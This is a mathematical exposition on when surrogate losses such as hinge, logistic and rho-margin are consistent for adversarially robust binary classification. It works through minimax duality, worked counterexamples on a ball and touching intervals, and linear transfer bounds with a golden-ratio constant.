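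A linear function can cause the same failure as the isolated point at the centre, which has probability zero and would not affect the risk without an attacker. An example with Euclidean distance is $f(x)=x_1/(nR)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate measured from the centre. The attacker can change $x_1$ by $2R$ in either direction, which is enough to give any input in the ball the wrong sign, so the adversarial classification risk is again 1. The adversarial hinge risk is $1+2/n$. In both examples, the failure comes from small scores that take both signs within the attacker's reach.

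In this example, the constant function 0 minimises both adversarial risks and $f_n$ converges to it, so checking only exact minimisers of the surrogate risk would miss the problem. Frank and Niles-Weed show that, without an attacker, a loss is consistent exactly when every minimiser of the surrogate risk (allowing infinite scores) also minimises the classification risk, so comparing minimisers is enough. Under attack that equivalence fails, and one has to study functions that are only close to optimal, which are also the functions that training produces. If the ideal score is 0 over some region, a trained model's scores there will fluctuate slightly around 0, so the attacker can find both positive and negative scores.

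### Certain labels and a small budget

The ball is an extreme case, with random labels and a budget as wide as the data. A calculation on the touching intervals shows that neither feature is needed. Let the score be 1 to the right of 0.1 and −1 to the left of −0.1. Inside $[-0.1,0.1]$, let it alternate between $1/n$ and $-1/n$ on narrow strips, with $1/n$ on the leftmost strip and $-1/n$ on the rightmost.

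An attack can move an input labelled +1 from any point between 0 and 0.2 into the rightmost strip, so the input's smallest margin is $-1/n$ and its hinge loss is $1+1/n$. An input labelled +1 beyond 0.2 can reach only points with a score of 1, so its loss is 0. The +1 inputs between 0 and 0.2 have density 1/2, so they contribute $0.1(1+1/n)$ to the hinge risk and 0.1 to the classification risk. By symmetry, the other class contributes the same amounts.

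| | This function | Minimum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial hinge risk | $0.2+0.2/n$ | 0.2 | $0.2/n$ |
| Adversarial classification risk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At $n=100$ the hinge risk is within 0.002 of its minimum, but the classifier's error rate under attack is twice the lowest achievable. Other convex losses that tend to 0 at large margins behave the same way if the outer scores are $n$ and $-n$ instead of 1 and −1. For example, the logistic risk at $n=100$ is then about 0.001 above its minimum.

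The labels in this example are deterministic, but the attacker makes them random by moving pairs of inputs with opposite labels to the same point. After the attack, both labels are equally likely at each input in $[-0.1,0.1]$, so small scores of mixed sign there have almost no effect on the average convex loss. The attacker can do this wherever the classes are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

The result shows that a low convex surrogate risk cannot rule out such a function, but it does not show that training with a convex loss ends at one. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen surrogates may explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean data. Such a gap can also have another cause. In the touching intervals example, the best possible error is 0 without an attacker and 0.1 with one, so even a perfect choice of loss would leave a gap. Convex losses do have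 guarantees on some distributions, the simplest being those on which some classifier makes no errors under attack.

### The condition for consistency

The calculation at a single input suggests what a loss needs. A mixture of signs costs at least $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta)$, and $C^*_\phi$ is largest at 1/2, so the cost is bounded below at every $\eta$ if it is positive at $\eta=1/2$. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is also enough for whole distributions. For continuous, non-negative, non-increasing losses that tend to 0 at large margins, $\phi$ is adversarially consistent if and only if

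$$C^*_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0).$$

A score of 0 has expected loss $\phi(0)$ whatever the label probabilities, so $C^*_\phi(1/2)$ cannot exceed $\phi(0)$. A loss fails the condition only when the two are equal, which means that 0 is among the best scores when both labels are equally likely. Such a loss can still have a transfer bound without an attacker, as the hinge and logistic losses do, but under attack it has no transfer bound that holds for all distributions.

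The condition keeps the best scores away from 0 at every label probability, including probabilities very close to 1/2. To see why, split the conditional risk into two parts:

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha)=\big(\eta-\tfrac12\big)\big(\phi(\alpha)-\phi(-\alpha)\big)+\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big).$$

The second part is the conditional risk when both labels are equally likely. Let $a$ be the smallest non-negative score that minimises it. If the condition holds, $a$ is positive, and on $[-a,a]$ the second part is minimised only at $\pm a$. For $\eta>1/2$, the first part never increases with $\alpha$ and is lower at $a$ than at $-a$. Every score strictly between $-a$ and $a$ therefore gives a larger sum than $a$ does, so none of them is optimal. The case $\eta<1/2$ follows by symmetry.

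Frank and Niles-Weed also need a quantitative version. They show that there are positive numbers $c$ and $\delta$ such that, for every $\eta$, any score in $[-c,c]$ has an expected loss at least $\delta$ above the minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, one can calculate that $c=\rho/2$ and $\delta=1/4$ work. For the hinge loss no such pair exists, because when the two labels are equally likely, every score between −1 and 1 minimizes the expected loss.

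The proof that this prevents the failure on the ball compares an attacker who responds to the classifier with one who commits in advance to the worst distribution of moved inputs. If $f$ is nearly optimal for the surrogate risk, it is also nearly optimal against the committed attacker, so few of the moved inputs have scores in $[-c,c]$. The responding attacker can also raise the surrogate loss only slightly more than the committed one does. Suppose an input labelled +1 still has a score above $c$ after the committed attacker moves it. To cause an error, the responding attacker must move it to a point where the score is 0 or less, which raises the loss by at least the fixed amount $\phi(0)-\phi(c)$. Because the total increase in loss is so small, this can happen to only a small share of inputs. The two attackers therefore cause almost the same number of errors, and the ordinary theory applies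 to the committed attacker.

This comparison fails for the hinge loss on the ball. A committed attacker can do no better than leave the data in place, which gives $f_n$ a hinge risk of 1 and an error of 1/2. An attacker who responds to $f_n$ raises the hinge risk by only $1/n$ but the error by 1/2.

The table applies the condition to the six losses from the first section, the ordinary sigmoid, and the smooth convex loss of Mohri and Zhong. The fifth column gives the excess surrogate risk of $f_{100}$ on the ball, where its excess classification risk is 0.5.

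| Loss | $\phi(0)$ | $C^*_\phi(1/2)$ | Best scores for a coin-toss label | Excess of $f_{100}$ | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | all from −1 to 1 | 0.010 | no |
| Squared hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.020 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.005 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | no |
| Mohri and Zhong | 2.386 | 2.386 | all from −1 to 1 | 0.010 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | all | 0.0025 | no |
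| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | $\rho$ or more, $-\rho$ or less | 0.5 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau=1$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | no finite score | 0.233 | yes |

The sigmoid shows that giving up convexity is not enough. Its values at $s$ and $-s$ add up to 1, so when the two labels are equally likely, every score, including 0, has the same expected loss. Meunier and colleagues show that every loss with this symmetry fails, including the usual ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1. Moving the ramp one unit to the right gives the ρ-margin loss with $\rho=2$, which passes because a score of 0 then has a loss of 1 for both labels. Shifting a convex loss does not help, because the shifted loss is still convex.

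A loss can also pass by a very small amount. For the shifted sigmoid, $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2)$ is about $\tau/4$ when $\tau$ is small, so it is about 0.01 at $\tau=0.04$. This loss is adversarially consistent, but a model whose excess surrogate risk is slightly above 0.01 could still misclassify every input on the ball under attack.

### Linear models and the limits of calibration

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) started this line of work with *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, which they later rewrote as a corrigendum. They studied linear classifiers $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with $\theta$ of length 1, where moving an input by $\varepsilon$ can lower its margin by exactly $\varepsilon$. The attacker therefore succeeds whenever the original margin is at most $\varepsilon$, so a suitable surrogate has to penalise every score between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$,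 even one with the correct sign.

They evaluated the surrogate at the original input instead of the worst perturbation, and asked whether it was calibrated, meaning consistent at each input taken alone. No convex loss is. With a coin-toss label, the expected convex loss is symmetric in the score and lowest at 0, in the middle of the band that the loss ought to penalise. For bounded, non-increasing losses with a further shape condition, they proved that calibration holds exactly when

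$$\phi(\varepsilon)+\phi(-\varepsilon)>\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\quad\text{for all }\alpha\text{ between }\varepsilon\text{ and }1.$$

The shifted sigmoid satisfies this for every $\tau>0$. In an example with a budget of 0.1, Bao and colleagues fitted two linear classifiers, one with a shifted ramp loss and one with a shifted hinge loss. The ramp classifier had 1.2% of the inputs within 0.1 of its decision boundary, and the hinge classifier had 10.4%, although the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unperturbed data. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory, but one example cannot show how large the difference usually is.

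Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibrated losses are consistent. Awasthi and colleagues refuted this with a distribution on the unit disk. They label each point by a linear rule, then flip labels at random with unequal probabilities. The original rule remains the best linear classifier under attack, but minimising the surrogate leads to a different one. The counterexample applies to every continuous margin loss and to non-increasing losses evaluated at the worst perturbation. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in the corrigendum, but their results on calibration survived with small changes.

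Getting from calibration to consistency also requires assuming that the minimum risk equals the average, over inputs, of the lowest expected loss at each input. Ingo Steinwart identified this assumption in 2007. It always holds when there is no attacker and all measurable functions are available. It fails for linear classifiers because one vector $\theta$ sets all the scores. With an attacker, it fails even when every function is available, as in the example of the touching intervals.

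Meunier and colleagues therefore returned to the class of all measurable functions. The shifted sigmoid belongs to their family of shifted odd losses, of the form $\phi(t)=\lambda+\psi(t-\tau)$, where $\tau>0$ and $\psi$ is a decreasing function with $\psi(-t)=-\psi(t)$. They proved that these losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent, but proved only the weaker property that a sequence minimising the adversarial surrogate risk reaches the lowest possible error against an attacker who commits first. They noted that their proof never used the shift and that a proof of consistency would probably need it. The ball example confirms this, since the unshifted sigmoid has the weaker property there but still fails against an attacker who responds.

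Frank and Niles-Weed settled the conjecture a year later, since every shifted odd loss meets their condition. Meunier and colleagues had found that a non-increasing loss that strictly decreases near 0 is adversarially calibrated exactly when it is consistent without an attacker and a score of 0 does not minimize the expected loss for two equally likely labels. The second requirement is Frank and Niles-Weed's condition, $C^*_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0)$, and it implies the first. Calibration and consistency therefore select the same losses from this group when all measurable functions are available, even though the standard argument from calibration to consistency fails. They do not select the same losses for linear models, where the disk example applies even to the ρ-margin loss.

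## Rewriting the adversarial risk as an ordinary risk under the worst attack

A duality theorem makes the averaging step of the standard proof work again by replacing the original data distribution with the distribution after a well-chosen attack. Under that distribution, the minimum adversarial risk is the average of the lowest possible loss at each point, just as the minimum ordinary risk is under the original distribution.

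### Distributions within the attacker's reach

The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a distribution $\mathbb Q$, written $\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\mathbb Q)$, is the set of all distributions the attacker can produce from $\mathbb Q$ by moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker may split the mass at a point and send the parts in different directions. Labels stay fixed, so the attacker separately turns $\mathbb P_0$ into some $\mathbb P_0'$ and $\mathbb P_1$ into some $\mathbb P_1'$.

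The formal definition uses couplings. A coupling $\gamma$ of $\mathbb Q$ and $\mathbb Q'$ is a distribution over pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ follows $\mathbb Q$ and $x'$ follows $\mathbb Q'$, so it records how much mass moves from where to where. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_\infty(\mathbb Q,\mathbb Q')=\inf_\gamma\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\|x-x'\|,$$

where the essential supremum is the longest move, ignoring moves of total probability zero. The ball contains every $\mathbb Q'$ with $W_\infty(\mathbb Q,\mathbb Q')\le\varepsilon$. More familiar Wasserstein distances average the length of the moves. If all the mass starts at 0 and 1% of it moves to 10, the average move is 0.1 but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10. Only the longest move matters here, because the budget applies to each input.

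Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that, for any Borel function $g$,

$$\int\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}g(x')\,d\mathbb Q(x)=\sup_{\mathbb Q'\in\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\mathbb Q)}\int g\,d\mathbb Q'.$$

The right side cannot be larger, since no input can move to a point where $g$ exceeds its supremum within reach. It is no smaller because the attacker can send each input to a point where $g$ is largest, or as close to largest as desired. Applying this to both classes gives

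$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)=\sup_{\mathbb P_0',\,\mathbb P_1'}\left[\int\phi(f)\,d\mathbb P_1'+\int\phi(-f)\,d\mathbb P_0'\right],$$

where each $\mathbb P_i'$ ranges over $\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\mathbb P_i)$. The bracket is an ordinary surrogate risk, calculated on the moved data. The same formula holds for $R^\varepsilon$ with indicators in place of $\phi$.

### The minimax theorems

In this formula the attacker still responds to $f$. Now suppose the attacker commits to a pair $(\mathbb P_0',\mathbb P_1')$ first, and we choose the classifier afterwards. This is an ordinary classification problem, which we can solve point by point. Let $\mathbb P'=\mathbb P_0'+\mathbb P_1'$, and let $\eta'$ be the probability of label +1 at each point after the move. The lowest ordinary risks are

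$$\bar R(\mathbb P_0',\mathbb P_1')=\int\min(\eta',1-\eta')\,d\mathbb P',\qquad \bar R_\phi(\mathbb P_0',\mathbb P_1')=\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb P'.$$

Any attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk. For every $f$, the adversarial risk is at least the ordinary risk of $f$ on the moved data, which is at least $\bar R$ or $\bar R_\phi$. The minimax theorems state that the best attack makes this lower bound exact:

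$$R^\varepsilon_*=\max_{\mathbb P_0',\,\mathbb P_1'}\bar R(\mathbb P_0',\mathbb P_1'),\qquad R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}=\max_{\mathbb P_0',\,\mathbb P_1'}\bar R_\phi(\mathbb P_0',\mathbb P_1').$$

So an attacker loses nothing by committing to the best attack in advance. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved the equality for the classification risk and described it as an equilibrium in a zero-sum game between attacker and classifier. Their theorem for Euclidean space assumed that both classes have densities. Frank and Niles-Weed later removed that assumption, which matters for examples with point masses.

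Frank and Niles-Weed proved the theorem for the surrogate risk. It covers every non-negative, non-increasing loss that tends to 0 at large margins and satisfies a mild continuity condition. All six losses in the first section qualify, including the non-convex ones. Some function attains the minimum, although for losses such as the exponential its scores may have to be infinite.

A pair that attains the maximum is an optimal attack, written $(\mathbb P_0^*,\mathbb P_1^*)$. There may be several. Let $\mathbb P^*$ be the sum of the two measures, and $\eta^*$ the probability of label +1 under them.

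For the classification risk, the maximum can be interpreted by pairing inputs with opposite labels. At each point, $\min(\eta',1-\eta')$ is the share of the rarer label, so all of that label's mass can be paired with equal mass of the other label at the same point. The attacker can move two inputs to the same point exactly when they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, for instance by moving both to the midpoint. The minimum adversarial classification risk is therefore the largest mass of −1 inputs that one can match, one to one, with +1 inputs at most $2\varepsilon$ away. This extends the pairing argument from the first section to arbitrary data.

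### Two points and two intervals

Suppose the input is 0 for label −1 and 1 for label +1, and each label has probability 1/2. If $\varepsilon<1/2$, the attacker can move the −1 input only within $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ and the +1 input only within $[1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$. These intervals do not overlap, so $\eta'$ is 0 or 1 after any attack, and $\bar R=0$. A threshold at 1/2 therefore makes no errors.

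At $\varepsilon=1/2$, the attacker can move both classes to the midpoint, where $\eta^*=1/2$. Then $\bar R=1/2$, and the lowest adversarial classification risk jumps from 0 to 1/2. Always predicting −1 attains this value. The minimum surrogate risk also jumps, from 0 to $C^*_\phi(1/2)$, which is 1 for the hinge loss, 0.69 for the logistic loss and 1/2 for the ρ-margin loss.

Pydi and Jog observe that the adversarial risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. The two-point example shows that a distance of exactly $2\varepsilon$ may not be enough, but Frank notes that it is enough if the data have a density. For example, if the classes fill $[-1.1,-0.1]$ and $[0.1,1.1]$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can move only the endpoints $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to the same point, and these endpoints have probability zero.

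The touching intervals have a density but no gap. Let the attacker shift every −1 input to the right by 0.1 and every +1 input to the left by 0.1. The −1 inputs now fill $[-0.9,0.1]$ and the +1 inputs fill $[-0.1,0.9]$, each with density 1/2. In the overlap $[-0.1,0.1]$ both labels are equally likely, and elsewhere the label is certain. So

$$\bar R=\int_{-0.1}^{0.1}\tfrac12\,dx=0.1,\qquad \bar R_\phi=0.2\,C^*_\phi(\tfrac12).$$

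Therefore, no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 0.1, and $f(x)=x$ has exactly 0.1, so the function and the attack are both optimal. For the hinge loss, $\bar R_\phi$ is 0.2, which matches the minimum calculated in the first section. For any budget $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, the same shift gives a minimum classification risk of $\varepsilon$, so the risk in this example rises steadily with the budget instead of jumping.

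### Estimating the minimum from a sample

Evaluating the right-hand side of a transfer bound requires the minimum surrogate risk, and duality offers a way to calculate such minima from data. For a finite sample, the minimum classification risk over all functions is given by the size of a maximum matching between −1 and +1 inputs at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which standard algorithms find efficiently. The hardness result in the first section concerns restricted model classes. But the sample minimum can be far from the true minimum. For example, it is 0 whenever no two sampled inputs with opposite labels are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, whatever the true value. Its average over samples never exceeds the true minimum, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample.

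*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) uses the same duality to prove two central limit theorems for the minimum adversarial risk. One shows that the minimum risk on a sample of $n$ points is approximately normally distributed around its expected value, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$. It does not establish how far that expected value is from the true minimum. The other theorem is centred at the true minimum, but it applies to data with added noise.

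Neither theorem covers the hard distance limit used here. Kim and Kwon let the attacker move inputs any distance but penalize the move, for example by $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, because a hard limit makes the minimum risk discontinuous. In their example, three classes can all reach one point, and moving one class away by an arbitrarily small distance lowers the minimum risk from 2/3 to 1/3. Similarly, in the two-point example with $\varepsilon=1/2$, the minimum falls from 1/2 to 0 if the +1 input is at 1.001 instead of 1.

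The theorems also concern the classification error of probabilistic classifiers, so they do not provide error bars for $R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}$. Kim and Kwon's guarantee for a classifier fitted to a sample of size $n$ weakens in high dimensions. Its error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for inputs with $d\ge3$ features, so with 100 features, halving the bound takes $2^{100}$ times as much data. Actual errors may shrink faster than the bound.

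### One attack for both risks

Frank proves that every optimal attack in the minimax theorem for the surrogate risk is also optimal in the one for the classification risk. The proof assumes that the loss is consistent without an attacker, and the result can fail otherwise. It fails, for example, for the convex loss that equals $1-2t$ for negative margins and $\max(0,1-t/2)$ for the rest. The abrupt change in slope at 0 makes a score of 0 optimal for every $\eta$ between 0.2 and 0.8. In the two-point example with $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker can send 60% of the −1 mass and 40% of the +1 mass to one point, and the remainder to another. This attack maximises $\bar R_\phi$ but gives $\bar R=0.4$, while moving everything to one point gives 0.5.

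The converse is false even for consistent losses. Suppose all the data are at one point, with mass 0.6 for label −1 and 0.4 for label +1. Leaving the data in place gives $\bar R=0.4$, and so does moving a mass of 0.2 with label −1 to a separate point, which leaves equal amounts of the two labels behind. But for the exponential loss, $\bar R_\phi$ is $2\sqrt{0.4\cdot0.6}\approx0.98$ in the first case and 0.8 in the second, because the attacker has revealed some of the labels. Both attacks are optimal for classification, but only the first is optimal for the surrogate. Frank's proofs therefore start with an optimal attack for the surrogate risk and use it for both risks.

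### Splitting the excess risk

Fix an optimal attack $(\mathbb P_0^*,\mathbb P_1^*)$ for the surrogate risk, and let $\tilde R_\phi(f)$ be the ordinary surrogate risk of $f$ under it:

$$\tilde R_\phi(f)=\int C_\phi(\eta^*,f)\,d\mathbb P^*.$$

By the minimax theorem, $R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}=\int C^*_\phi(\eta^*)\,d\mathbb P^*$. Adding and subtracting $\tilde R_\phi(f)$ splits the excess surrogate risk into two parts:

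$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}=\underbrace{R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-\tilde R_\phi(f)}_{T_\phi(f)}+\underbrace{\int\big(C_\phi(\eta^*,f)-C^*_\phi(\eta^*)\big)\,d\mathbb P^*}_{E_\phi(f)}.$$

The attack term $T_\phi(f)$ is how much higher the surrogate risk of $f$ is under the worst attack on $f$ than under the optimal attack. It cannot be negative, because $R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)$ is a supremum over attacks that include the optimal one. The ordinary excess $E_\phi(f)$ is the excess surrogate risk of $f$ when there is no attacker and the data come from $(\mathbb P_0^*,\mathbb P_1^*)$. It cannot be negative either, because $C^*_\phi$ is the minimum of $C_\phi$ at each point.

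The excess classification risk splits in the same way:

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*=T(f)+E(f),$$

with the error count in place of $\phi$ and the same attack. This step requires the attack to be optimal for classification too. Otherwise $T(f)+E(f)$ would exceed the true excess by a fixed amount and could never tend to zero.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a function minimises the adversarial surrogate risk exactly when $T_\phi(f)$ and $E_\phi(f)$ are both zero (the complementary slackness conditions). A zero attack term means that one fixed attack is the strongest against every minimiser of the surrogate risk, which they suggest may explain transfer attacks. The theorem supports this explanation only for networks close to the adversarial optimum, so it does not explain why attacks transfer between networks trained without an attacker.

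For a consistent loss with $C^*_\phi(1/2)=\phi(0)$, the standard transfer bound applies unchanged to the ordinary excesses and gives $\Psi(E(f))\le E_\phi(f)$. The remaining term, $T(f)$, is the share of inputs that $f$ labels correctly after the optimal attack but that a different attack can push into the wrong class. If an input's score after the optimal attack is close to 0, the different attack may barely raise the loss, so the input can contribute fully to $T(f)$ and almost nothing to $T_\phi(f)$.

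The table splits the excess risks for functions from the earlier sections. On the ball, where the classes have the same distribution, leaving the data in place is an optimal attack. On the intervals, the attack is the shift by 0.1. The alternating function has scores of ±0.01 on narrow strips between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Data and function | Loss | $T_\phi$ | $E_\phi$ | $T$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
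| Ball, $f_{100}$ | hinge | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervals, alternating, $n=100$ | hinge | 0.002 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Intervals, $x$ | hinge | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals, $x-0.3$ | hinge | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ball, $f_{100}$ | ρ-margin, $\rho=1$ | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 |

In both counterexamples for the hinge loss, all the excess error is in the attack term $T$, while the corresponding surrogate term $T_\phi$ is small. The ordinary excess $E_\phi$ is zero because both labels are equally likely wherever the small scores matter, which makes those scores optimal for the hinge loss.

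The increasing functions $x$ and $x-0.3$ have no attack term. For any non-decreasing score on the intervals, the worst attack moves −1 inputs as far right and +1 inputs as far left as possible, which is also the optimal attack. The standard bound then applies unchanged, so the excess adversarial error of every such function is at most its excess hinge risk.

This does not hold on the ball, where even the linear function $x_1/(nR)$ fails. The worst attack on that function sends the two classes to opposite sides. If the attacker had to commit to this attack, the classes would be easy to tell apart, so it is far from optimal.

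The choice of optimal attack changes the split but not the total. On the intervals, the attacker could instead shift only the inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. This attack is also optimal, but for $f(x)=x$ it gives $T_\phi=0.08$ and $E_\phi=0.32$ instead of 0 and 0.40. A proof may use whichever optimal attack is most convenient.

The last row of the table shows how an adversarially consistent loss avoids the failure. For $f_{100}$ on the ball, the ρ-margin loss has a smaller attack term than the hinge loss, but its ordinary excess is 0.495. This excess is large because scores near 0 are far from optimal for the ρ-margin loss even when both labels are equally likely. A bound on $T(f)$ can therefore use $E_\phi(f)$ for inputs whose scores are near 0 after the optimal attack and $T_\phi(f)$ for the others, as Frank's case analysis does.

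## Linear bounds and their constants

For the ρ-margin loss, a transfer bound under attack takes only a few lines. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}$$

for every function, every data distribution and every budget. If training brings the excess ρ-margin risk down to 0.01, the error under attack is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable.

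### The ρ-margin loss

The ρ-margin loss equals 1 whenever the margin is 0 or negative, and it is never below 0. It is therefore at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every input, which gives $R^\varepsilon(f)\le R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)$. If the two risks have the same minimum, subtracting it from each side gives the bound.

The two minimal adversarial risks are equal because $C^*_\phi(\eta)=\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ for this loss, with the minimum attained at a score of $\rho$ or $-\rho$. The smallest possible probability of error at an input is also $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$. In the minimax theorems, the attacker therefore maximises the same quantity for both risks, so the two maxima are equal.

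One can also check this without duality. If a function takes only the values $\rho$ and $-\rho$, its ρ-margin loss is 1 at every point it labels wrongly and 0 elsewhere, so its adversarial surrogate and classification risks are equal. Any classifier can be written as such a function, so the minimum surrogate risk is at most $R^\varepsilon_*$. It is also at least $R^\varepsilon_*$, because $R^\varepsilon(f)\le R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)$.

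For the alternating function on the touching intervals at $n=100$, the excess error is 0.1, but the excess hinge risk is 0.002. The ρ-margin loss with $\rho=1$, by contrast, is 1 on inputs that the attacker can push into the wrong class and 0 on all others. The ρ-margin risk is therefore 0.2 and its minimum is 0.1, so the excess ρ-margin risk is 0.1, equal to the excess error.

The constant is 1 for every $\rho$, but the excess surrogate risk of a given function depends on $\rho$. The function $f(x)=x$ on the same intervals has no excess error, but its excess $\rho$-margin risk is 0.495 at $\rho=1$ and 0.05 at $\rho=0.1$. A smaller $\rho$ therefore gives a tighter guarantee for this function. However, the loss has zero gradient outside margins between 0 and $\rho$, so fewer inputs contribute to training when $\rho$ is smaller.

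### A linear bound for other losses

Frank and Niles-Weed left the extension to other losses as an open problem. Frank later proved a linear bound that covers every adversarially consistent loss and, on some distributions, convex losses.

The bound involves an optimal attack for the surrogate risk. Suppose that some such attack satisfies Massart's noise condition with margin $\alpha$, so that after the attack the probability $\eta^*$ of label +1 is at least $\alpha$ away from 1/2 almost everywhere. Let

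$$\Delta_\alpha=\phi(0)-C^*_\phi\big(\tfrac12-\alpha\big).$$

If $\Delta_\alpha$ is positive, then for every function $f$

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\Delta_\alpha}\,\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}\big).$$

The first factor is about 2.62. At any point that satisfies the noise condition, the expected loss of a score of 0 is at least $\Delta_\alpha$ above the minimum.

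For an adversarially consistent loss, $\Delta_0$ is positive, so one can take $\alpha=0$, which every distribution satisfies, and the bound holds for all data. For a convex loss, $\Delta_0$ is zero, so the theorem needs a positive $\alpha$, and the constant grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The formula doesn't include the number of features or the budget, though the budget matters through its effect on $\alpha$.

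Apart from the factor of 2.62, this is the standard linear bound with the noise condition applied to the attacked data instead of the original data. On the touching intervals, every label is certain before the attack, which is the best case for Massart's condition, but the optimal attack creates a region where both labels are equally likely. The theorem then gives no bound for a convex loss. Frank leaves open which conditions on the original data guarantee a positive margin after the attack, except when some classifier makes no errors.

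### Where the golden ratio comes from

The proof splits the excess at each input into an ordinary excess and an attack term. Suppose an input at $x$ has label +1 and the optimal attack moves it to $x'$. The input has ordinary error if $f$ gives $x'$ the less likely label under $\eta^*$. It has additional error if $f$ labels $x'$ as +1 but some other point within the attacker's reach from $x$ has a score of 0 or less. The corresponding parts of the surrogate excess are the ordinary excess at $x'$ and the increase in loss when the attacker responds to $f$.

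The standard bound handles ordinary error, which is at most $1/\Delta_\alpha$ times the ordinary surrogate excess. For additional error, Frank picks a positive score $\beta$ at which the loss has fallen slightly below $\phi(0)$:

$$\phi(\beta)=\phi(0)-t\,\Delta_\alpha,$$

where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof fixes at the end. Such a score exists because the loss is continuous and falls to 0 at large margins. There are now three cases.

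If there is no additional error, the standard bound is enough and the constant is $1/\Delta_\alpha$.

Suppose there is additional error and $f(x')\ge\beta$. The loss is at most $\phi(\beta)$ at $x'$ and at least $\phi(0)$ at the point the attacker chooses, so the attacker raises the loss by at least $t\Delta_\alpha$. One additional error is therefore at most $1/(t\Delta_\alpha)$ times the rise in loss.

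The remaining inputs have additional error and a score between 0 and $\beta$. These are the inputs behind the counterexamples for convex losses, since the attacker can change the sign of the score with almost no rise in loss. The ordinary surrogate excess takes over here. Both $f(x')$ and $-f(x')$ are below $\beta$, so the expected loss at $x'$ is at least $\phi(\beta)$ whatever the label probabilities are. It exceeds the minimum by at least

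$$\phi(\beta)-C^*_\phi\big(\tfrac12-\alpha\big)=(1-t)\,\Delta_\alpha.$$

The additional error is then at most $1/((1-t)\Delta_\alpha)$ times the ordinary surrogate excess. The same excess must also bound the ordinary error at $x'$, which adds $1/\Delta_\alpha$ to the constant.

Over the three cases, the largest constant is $1/\Delta_\alpha$ times the larger of

$$\frac1t\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{1}{1-t}.$$

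Raising $t$ lowers the first expression and raises the second, so the best $t$ makes them equal, which gives $t^2-3t+1=0$. The solution between 0 and 1 is $t=(3-\sqrt5)/2\approx0.38$, and the common value is $1/t=(3+\sqrt5)/2$, the square of the golden ratio. The same argument works for inputs with label −1, and summing over all inputs gives the theorem.

The golden ratio comes from the way the proof divides up the surrogate excess, and a different division would give a different constant. For the ρ-margin loss, ordinary error is at most the ordinary surrogate excess, but the proof uses the weaker factor $1/\Delta_0=2$. Using 1 instead of 2 replaces $1+1/(1-t)$ by $\tfrac12+1/(1-t)$ and lowers the constant for this loss from 5.24 to about 4.56, still well above the constant of 1 from the direct proof. Frank also mentions a variant that takes $t=1/2$ and bounds the two kinds of error separately,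 which gives a constant of 5 for the ρ-margin loss.

### Data with no unavoidable errors

When some classifier makes no errors under attack, so that $R^\varepsilon_*=0$, Frank's bound loses the factor of 2.62:

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;\frac{1}{\phi(0)}\,\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}\big).$$

The bound holds for any loss in the first section's list, convex or not. By the minimax theorem, if the minimum error is zero, no attack can move points with opposite labels to the same place. Every label therefore remains certain after any attack, so $C^*_\phi(\eta')$ is zero almost everywhere and the minimum surrogate risk is zero. The bound then reduces to $R^\varepsilon(f)\le R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)/\phi(0)$, the inequality from the first section that holds for all data.

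The counterexamples for convex losses cannot occur on such data, because they rely on inputs for which a score near 0 is optimal after the attack, and this data has none. If a function takes both signs within the attack's reach of 2% of the inputs, its surrogate risk is at least $0.02\,\phi(0)$. The minimum surrogate risk is 0, so the function's excess surrogate risk is also at least $0.02\,\phi(0)$.

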